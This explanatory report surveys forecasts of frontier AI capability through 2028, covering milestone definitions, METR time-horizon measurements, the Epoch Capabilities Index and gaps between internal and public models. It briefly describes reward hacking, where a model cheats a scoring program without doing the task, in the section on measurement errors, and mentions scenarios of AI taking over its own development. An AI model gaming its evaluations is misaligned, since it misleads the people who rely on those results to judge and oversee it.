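# Forecasts of frontier AI progress for 2026 to 2028 and the evidence that would change them

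## What is being forecast, and how to read a forecast

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the leading ones. A fairly small community of researchers tries to predict how fast these models will improve at writing software, finding and exploiting security flaws, and doing AI research. Research ability gets the most attention because a model that has it can help build its own successor. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Two organisations supply much of the evidence. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI models can do, sometimes with access to the companies' internal data. The AI Futures Project publishes dated forecasts along with the mathematical model behind them. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027.

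### Level, pace and date

Disputes about "AI timelines" tend to conflate the current level of capability, how fast it is rising, and when models will reach some milestone. The date follows from the level and the pace, once someone has decided what level of capability the milestone requires.

The forecast date for a milestone depends on both the best model's current score and the pace of progress. Anthropic scores its models on AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a note on the forum LessWrong, put the recent trend in those scores at about 29 points a year. Suppose a milestone lies 29 points above today's best model. At that pace it is a year away, and at half that pace, roughly the rate before October 2025, it is two years away. If the best model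 turns out to be 1.7 points better than expected, the date at the faster pace is only three weeks earlier.

Level and pace are hard to tell apart because a one-off jump looks much like a faster climb on a chart. METR spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that software can check. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the philosopher Toby Ord's different reading of the test scores. A Claude model called Mythos came out of a much bigger training run, and bigger runs usually bring a one-time gain. On this reading, the pace is only about 1.4 times the old one after allowing for that gain. Both readings imply the same level today, but after two years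 they differ by about a year's progress at the old rate.

Pace also differs from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or a team's own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR, however, put the speed-up in the company's progress at about 2x. Self-reports probably run high, but even a team of much faster workers would have to wait for computing power to run its experiments, so a 2x gain in progress takes far more than a 2x gain in productivity.

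### The milestones

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets out a sequence of milestones from the automation of coding to superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, has her own scale, based on what would happen to a field's output if all the people in it stopped working. The table gives both scales. Its wording for Automated Coder follows AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and its wording for Superhuman AI Researcher follows *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026).

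| Milestone | Test for having reached it |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | The AI's lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one |
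| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | At virtually all cognitive tasks, the AI's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional |
| Cotra's adequacy | With every human gone, AI research would still move forward, however slowly |
| Cotra's parity | Losing the AIs would slow AI research more than losing all the humans |
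| Cotra's supremacy | AI research would go faster without the humans |

Automated Coder and parity both compare the effect of losing the people with the effect of losing the AI. Automated Coder covers only software engineering, while parity covers the whole technical staff. Neither requires AI to beat people at every part of the job. SAR is stricter than parity because it compares AI with the best humans in the world rather than the company's own staff.

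Cotra explains the scale with farming. Without machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90%, and without people they would fall by 100%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more useful. Farming has not reached even adequacy, since machines can't run a farm without people. In 2026, Cotra thought, but was not sure, that AI research had not reached adequacy either and that agents left alone would get stuck within weeks. AI research may reach adequacy without anyone noticing, since no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it.

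Cotra writes that when a forecaster expects a milestone within a few years, changing its definition can easily double or triple the median time to reach it. Cotra guesses that parity will come a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy up to a year after that. One forecaster could therefore give answers about three years apart to the question of when AI will "automate AI research", depending on the definition. Cotra had earlier used a different threshold, the point at which firing all the technical staff would slow the leading company by less than 25%, and called the 25% figure arbitrary. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra judged that this point and parity would come at similar times, given how noisy the forecasts are.

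Definitions have moved dates by much more than that. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, gave a median date of 2047 or 2116 for human-level AI, depending on how the question defined it. The date for TED-AI similarly depends on how one reads the word "virtually" in its definition. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog compared this to predicting when spaceships will go "almost" at the speed of light, where 99% is much harder than 98%. Anthropic defines "powerful AI" as, among other things, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. This was too imprecise to establish what would prove Anthropic's prediction wrong, so Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote a more exact version. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a more demanding milestone, a population of AIs that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely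 without humans. In January 2026, Cotra thought this plausible within five to ten years.

A forecaster can also keep a definition but change the proxy used to measure it. The AI Futures Project has tied Automated Coder to a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, cut the 80% horizon required for Automated Coder from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, as he then assumed, this change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

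Forecasts of the same milestone may still give dates for different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until a system exists, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The milestones in the table concern what a system can do, and effects on the wider economy could come well after a system reaches them.

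### Medians, ranges and the long right tail

A median forecast is the date that a forecaster thinks is equally likely to be too early or too late. It shows little about how sure the forecaster is. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a median of mid-2032 for the automation of coding, with a 10% chance that it would come before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. That range runs from five years before his median to more than fifty years after it.

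Statisticians call this lopsided shape a long right tail. Most forecasts of AI milestones have it, because an event that has not happened yet cannot arrive earlier than today, but many things could delay it by decades. Lifland stretched the late side partly to allow for possible shortages of training data and undiscovered mistakes in the model. Full coding automation in late 2027 would have surprised Lifland without refuting the forecast.

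The tail also pulls the median later than the single most likely year, which has caused confusion. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described *AI 2027* as built around the prediction that 2027 was the most likely year for AI to automate coding, and presented the project's newer, later dates as a delay. But in a post on X explaining the revision, which the article quotes, Kokotajlo wrote that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". Both statements can be true, because in a skewed distribution 2027 can be the most likely single year while most of the probability lies after it.

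Ranges around a measurement need similar care, because they can cover different kinds of uncertainty. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, thezvi) quotes two ranges from METR. Anthropic's index scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For the company's true speed-up, METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. The confidence interval allows for noise in the scores, while the wider range is a judgement that also has to allow for the chance that the scores are a poor guide to capability.

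### What a forecast assumes

Some forecasts are predictions of what will happen if nobody deliberately slows AI progress, rather than of what will happen overall. The AI Futures Project explicitly adopted this kind in August 2026, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made their dates conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. They admitted that they had been unclear before. Their earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but in practice they had not thought much about it, and some of them had assumed the opposite. Their dates from before and after August 2026 are therefore not quite forecasts of the same thing. The November update, in which all the authors expected SAR in 2027, similarly assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

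Converting a conditional forecast into an unconditional one requires the probability that the condition holds. For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down, and also see a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past that date. The unconditional chance is then 0.7 times 0.6, or 42%. This moves the median from before the end of 2028 to after it, even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

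The condition already does not hold exactly. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, for a recent model to allow more security work. Such a delay slows the frontier itself. OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, though later releases may only hide progress from the public.

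### Public and internal models

Companies use their newest models internally before they sell them, and they never sell some of them. METR's assessment of Anthropic included three internal models that scored higher than any public model at the time and whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. Anyone who looks only at public models will therefore underestimate the frontier.

They may also misjudge the pace. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The internal models do not fit that pattern, and including the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

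The size of the internal models' lead is less clear. The LessWrong note compares two of them with public models of the same date and finds gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 index points, or about three weeks of progress. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Three weeks looks more like a lower bound than a typical gap, because the two models in each pair are probably built on the same underlying model, and the strongest internal model has no public counterpart in the comparison. The companies also run their models with far more computing power than customers do, so the same model can accomplish more inside the company.

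Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. A three-month lag is worth about four index points at the old pace and about seven at the recent one, so faster progress widens the gap even if the lag stays the same. The lag may also lengthen, because building safety filters and products for the public takes effort that a company could spend on the next model. The gap affects how to read independent tests, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, covers only public models. METR has also assessed Anthropic from the inside, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

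### Checkable tasks and the state of the frontier

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task many times and strengthening whatever behaviour earned a reward. It works best when software can check the result, such as whether code passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. It is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) accordingly describes models as stronger at coding than at judgement.

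One model can therefore have different time horizons on different kinds of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check at around 20 times the horizon on METR's test suite, where its author had expected about four times. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the horizon seems to be two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. The horizon on the easiest tasks to check would then be 40 to 60 times the horizon on ordinary company work, or roughly two years of progress with horizons doubling every four months.

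In early December 2026 the leading public models were all a few weeks old. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (18 November). By Anthropic's own figures, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering test, against 62.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. An unreleased Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Models did much less well on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI, that models handle far shorter pieces of real work than the benchmark charts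 imply. He also argues that the length of task models could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than those charts would predict.

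## Coding: the length of task a model can finish

Forecasts of coding ability rely heavily on METR's time horizon because it converts many test scores into hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) explains the reasoning behind it. AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps, seemed to fail mostly because they could not string together a long series of actions, and less often because they lacked the skill for a single step. If so, the time a skilled person needs for a task should predict whether a model can finish it, and METR found that it predicted success strongly.

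### From human times to a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. An easy task might be to answer a factual question, which takes a person a few minutes with a web search. One of the longest, described by Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*, is to write code that matches incoming payments across time zones and currencies without processing any of them twice. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and METR's dataset gives the human time as 23 hours and 37 minutes.

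METR measures human times by paying contractors to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, typically with about four attempts per task. The contractors are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. If two contractors succeed, one in two hours and the other in eight, the task counts as four hours long.

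The model gets the same instructions. METR connects it to a scaffold and adjusts the setup on a few practice tasks. The scaffold is software that supplies tools and runs the model step by step. METR then runs the model six independent times on each test task, about 1,000 runs in all, and limits the time and the amount of text the model may process. This takes at least one to two weeks, partly because staff have to repair broken tasks and check for cheating.

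Every run ends in success or failure. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time for a task and p is the model's chance of completing it, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α for a given β, and β sets how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate q:

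t = 2^[(α − ln(q / (1 − q))) / β]

The 50% horizon is 2^(α/β), because even odds have a logarithm of zero. The 80% horizon, where the odds of success are four to one, is shorter by a factor that depends only on β.

Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, succeeds at 50% of tasks that are roughly 16 hours long. Naam puts its success rate at 80% for four-hour tasks. These figures imply a β of about 0.69, so the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. Mythos Preview would then complete about two thirds of eight-hour tasks and one third of 32-hour tasks.

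### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A model's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work alone for two hours. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. They often write code in one go where a person would revise it, and they need to look up less information.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original suite, but its success rate varied widely among tasks near that length. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knew which tasks fell into which group could rely on GPT-5 for some two-hour jobs and avoid wasting money on others.

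The two hours are also how long the task would take someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An engineer who already knows the code could often do the same work much faster, up to ten times faster by an estimate Naam cites. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

A long task must also be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes the next problem. The horizon applies only to the kinds of task in the suite. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

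### The measured pace

METR originally estimated in March 2025 that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Even then there were signs of faster growth. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research split the record by year in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and gave a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

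In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, METR found a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. The old suite gave 165 days for the same period.

Some of that change came from the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower early estimates and higher late ones make the trend line steeper, even though the models are the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

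Kinniment and colleagues published the next update on 20 November 2026, with tasks far longer than any in the original suite. Citing the update, The Information reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays both figures.

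Doubling times of 7, 4.3 and 3.6 months correspond to growth of about 3.3, 7 and 10 times a year. They don't necessarily show a steady acceleration, because they come from different tasks and depend heavily on the starting year. In January, using Time Horizon 1.1 with the older estimates for models before 2023, METR got a doubling time of 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. November's 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is slower than January's estimate for the trend since 2024. The figures support a marked speed-up around 2023 or 2024, but they are much weaker evidence that the pace rose again during 2026.

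The table shows the estimates behind the recent part of the trend. All but the last two rows are METR's January figures. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
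| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | roughly 16 hours | at the limit of the suite's reliable range |

METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so its current figures for the older models may differ from these. If the working week measured for GPT-6 Astra means 40 hours, the best measured horizon grew about 7.5 times in the year after Opus 4.5, or doubled roughly every four months. This rough comparison uses results from two different suites, but the doubling time is close to METR's own estimate.

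### Extending the trend to the end of 2028

Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon after m months is 40 × 2^(m/d) hours, where d is the doubling time in months. December 2027 is 13 months after November 2026, and December 2028 is 25 months after. In the table, a working week is 40 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | December 2027 | December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
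| 3.6 months | 490 hours (12 weeks) | 4,900 hours (about two and a half years) |
| 4.3 months | 325 hours (8 weeks) | 2,250 hours (just over a year) |
| 7 months | 145 hours (three and a half weeks) | 475 hours (12 weeks) |

The starting level matters less than the pace, as with Anthropic's index scores. If the true figure in November was 20 hours instead of 40, every entry halves, and models reach each task length one doubling time later. By the end of 2028, the task length in the fastest row is ten times that in the slowest, and the slowest row is roughly where the fastest was in December 2027.

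Growing from 40 hours to one working year takes about 5.6 doublings. The 50% horizon would reach that length in late July 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or around March 2030 if it doubles every seven. If the fourfold gap between Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons still holds, the 80% horizon runs two doublings behind and would reach a working year around March 2029 on the faster trend. In April 2026, Kokotajlo set a one-year horizon at 80% as the requirement for Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project nonetheless expected the harder SAR milestone in 2027, so its forecast depends on doubling times getting shorter or on a requirement that is easier to meet than this one.

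### Which way the curve may bend

Recursive self-improvement could bend the trend upward. If each model does more of the work of building its successor, as Rodriguez describes, each doubling of the horizon would take less time than the last.

The argument that growth in task length will slow is based on the computing power used for reinforcement learning. While reinforcement learning used only a small share of a company's computing power, the company could increase that share many times over without needing many more chips. Once the share is large, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a response to the January update, predicted for this reason that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months in November suggests that growth had not slowed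 by then, but the period covered by the prediction runs for another year.

Greenblatt's experience in 2025 is a reason not to expect too much from any one input. He had seen reasonable arguments that larger reinforcement learning runs could bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. The runs did get much larger, but he saw no very large jump and judged progress to be perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate.

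Even a modest, steady change in the doubling time makes a large difference by the end of 2028. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon in December 2028 is then nearly 100,000 hours, about twenty times the figure for a constant pace. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, the horizon is about 1,850 hours. In December 2027, however, the two horizons are only about 760 and 380 hours, compared with 490 at a constant pace. The interval for Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of twelve, so another year of data that noisy might not show whether doublings are getting faster or slower.

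Past data leave the shape of the trend uncertain. METR fitted three kinds of curve to data on models released up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. It adds that nobody could locate the ceiling from the lower half of such a curve anyway, because tiny changes in the data would change the estimate enormously.

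Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. In October 2026, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimating the shape of the curve from METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their curve predicts held-out results better than METR's. It is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

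This makes the trend since 2023 somewhat less impressive. GPT-4 began that period at about four minutes and OpenAI's o1 ended 2024 at about 40, so much of the growth in those two years crossed the flat stretch. But the flat stretch can't explain the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at one hour in February 2025, to Opus 4.5, at more than five hours nine months later. That is a doubling every 3.7 months, on the part of the scale where the straight line holds up well. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. METR does not use release dates in the fitting, so the pattern over time is not built into the method.

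### How far to trust the human times

The scale depends on knowing how long people take to finish each task, but METR has few measured times for the long tasks that decide a frontier model's score. Of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, only five had measured times. Across all of version 1.1, 29% of tasks lacked a valid measured time, usually because too few people had succeeded, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

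METR treats each human completion time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong reanalysis from 29 November, allowed for the uncertainty from few attempts, failed attempts and guessed times, and carried it through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

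The two results are consistent, because multiplying all the human times by the same number moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error of 2.3 times equals about 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it would move a forecast date by a little over four months. That is a problem for estimating what a model can do today, but it matters much less to a forecast than whether the doubling time is 3.6 months or seven.

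It is also uncertain whether the horizons are too high or too low. Counting people's failed attempts raises them by 28% to 47%, because a task that some contractors failed was harder than the successful contractors' times suggest. METR suspects the horizons are too high, because its contractors lacked the background that an expert on the job would have and so took longer.

METR may have given its harder tasks to its stronger contractors. If so, its time estimates for long tasks are too low for a typical professional, and the horizon has been doubling faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the unpublished data needed to test this.

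### Running out of hard tasks

A test can only place a model between the tasks it completes and the tasks it fails. When the best models complete nearly every task, the test is saturated, with too few failures left to set a precise upper bound. This happened to version 1.1 within weeks of its release. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so its interval extends to 66 hours. Lee (2026) wrote in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical accident. That was fair, because if the horizon had simply doubled every four months after Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 would have scored about eight hours, well inside its interval.

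When METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the suite. It added no more models to its chart before the November update. In the meantime, forecasters used general capability scores to predict the horizons of models that METR had not tested. They relied on a rule of thumb, described by Naam, that about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon.

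Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the alarm about Mythos Preview "breaking" the chart was unwarranted. He pointed out that the suite had reached its limit only at 50% success, not at 80% or 95%, and that an employer would hardly accept a worker who failed half the time. He is right about the headroom, and a four-hour reading at 80% is well within the suite's range. Much higher success rates are harder to measure. On the slope implied by Mythos Preview's two readings, its 99% horizon would be only about ten minutes. Measuring that requires a great many very short tasks, and a handful of faulty ones would badly distort the result. METR gives much the same reasons for not publishing a 99% figure. It expects the trend there to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar to each other,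 but has no measurements to confirm this.

The November suite adds longer tasks, which again gives it some room to measure stronger models, but the human times for those tasks are again mostly estimates, partly because measuring them takes so much labour. Timing four people on a single 500-hour task would take 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work. On the faster trend, models reach that task length around the end of 2027. Measurements of long horizons will therefore depend increasingly on judgements of how long a task would take a person.

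Another source of error is reward hacking, in which a model cheats by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones before settling on a score. For version 1.1, it also revised or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on, confusing or wrongly scored. Any cheating that reviewers miss counts as success and makes the measured horizon too long.

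By comparison, the software that runs the tests makes little difference. METR moved to a new system for version 1.1 and tested five models on the same tasks under both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old system, so scaffolds matter somewhat, but each model's new time horizon fell within its earlier confidence interval.

### Witkin's critique

Nathan Witkin makes the most sweeping case against the measure in *Against the METR graph*. He argues that it reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or endanger anyone, and that its fame shows how easily experts can accept flawed research that supports what they already believe. He considers the tasks contrived and calls the people METR timed an exceedingly small and biased sample of METR's peers.

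Much of Witkin's evidence about the tasks comes from METR, whose original paper listed ways in which they differ from real work. A program can score all of them, which rules out most goals that call for judgement. None involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalise mistakes. In its published answers, METR concedes these differences and adds that its agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole and not just by an automatic test. But METR disputes that this makes the trend meaningless, citing the similar exponential growth it found in other fields.

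METR's documentation answers the concern about the human testers less fully. It describes the contractors' skills and experience, and says that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This addresses doubts about their competence, but the sample is still small and atypical. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis provides a better defence, because uncertainty about the human times barely changed the doubling time. The small, unusual group of testers therefore casts doubt on whether a model's horizon is 12 hours rather than 6 or 25, but gives little reason to doubt that horizons have grown quickly, unless the testers' ability varied systematically with task length.

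Witkin's objection to the tasks is the stronger of the two, and later evidence supports it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of real research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, when the best models' time horizon on METR's suite was near a working week. A forecaster who reads "40 hours" as a week of an engineer's actual job therefore greatly overestimates what the models can do. Yet OpenAI's figure had been 23% in March, so models were also improving on realistic tasks, though from a much lower level. The time horizon cannot show whether they improve on those tasks as fast as on METR's suite.

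## Capability indices and training loss as measures of pace

METR's time horizon comes from a single suite of tasks, and for several months in 2026 the best models were too capable for the suite to measure well. Capability indices and pretraining loss are two measures of pace that don't depend on that suite. A capability index pools results from many benchmarks, so it can remain useful after models saturate any one of them. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, before reinforcement learning trains it to carry out tasks.

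### One scale for models and benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A plain average of benchmark scores would be useless over several years, because old models score near zero on new tests and new models score near 100% on old ones. Epoch therefore estimates an ability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, using this formula:

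score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model scores 73% when its ability is one unit above that difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above scores 88%, so the benchmark separates models sharply but only over a narrow range of ability.

Epoch fits all these values at once to best reproduce the known scores of about 200 models on about 50 benchmarks. Most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks, but Epoch can still place two models with no benchmark in common on the same scale if each shares one with a third model.

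The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so Epoch sets both by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale. A score of 150 therefore does not mean 15% more ability than a score of 130. The relative size of two gaps also depends on the assumption of an S-shaped curve, which makes a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark equal to a rise from 73% to 88%. Other curves can fit benchmark results about as well and would space the models somewhat differently.

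### The break in 2024

Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI fits one straight line to the scores of record-setting models before this change and another to the scores of those after it. The best score rose by about 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and has risen by 14 a year among reasoning models. The second line was also already 4.7 points above the first on the day o1-preview came out, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace.

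The date and size of the break depend on the method. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that the index accelerated by 90% starting in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model went on sale. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. With so few record-setting models, a gap of a few months is not surprising, but it weakens the case that reasoning models alone caused the change.

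Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the break more formally. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted later scores, mainly those from the following six months. The curves included a single straight line, two lines split at the arrival of reasoning models, and several curves that keep getting steeper. The four records were the index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

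The pair of lines did best on the first three, with a jump and then a pace two to three times the old one, but several of the steepening curves did nearly as well. The test is good evidence against one constant pace since 2023, but it can't distinguish a single step up from an acceleration that is still going on. That distinction matters more for a forecast to the end of 2028 than whether the pace has changed since 2023.

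WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that this is because WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that companies have not trained for. The record also includes only about a year of models from before the change, so an acceleration could have gone undetected. Still, the three metrics that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

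### Where the index stands

A page that Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026 still gives a slope of 14 points a year. The trend is based on scores from 1 September, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, had the highest score, 162.5. The 90% confidence interval for that score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to more than five months of progress at that rate.

Fable 5 still held the record twelve weeks after its release, and by September the trend line was nearly three points above its score. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because o1 held the record for fifteen weeks in the winter of 2024–25 and the trend then recovered. If the trend line continues at the same slope, it would reach about 170 at the start of 2027 and about 198 by the end of 2028. Epoch's 90% range for the next record-setting model at the start of 2027 is 166 to 176.

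Frontier-wide trends may also obscure differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of LessWrong notes begun in 2024, argues that the 2024 speed-up occurred only at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models did not speed up by a similar factor until late 2025, when Anthropic caught up on large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found in Anthropic's own index would be a delayed version of OpenAI's, and AI's help with research would not be needed to explain it.

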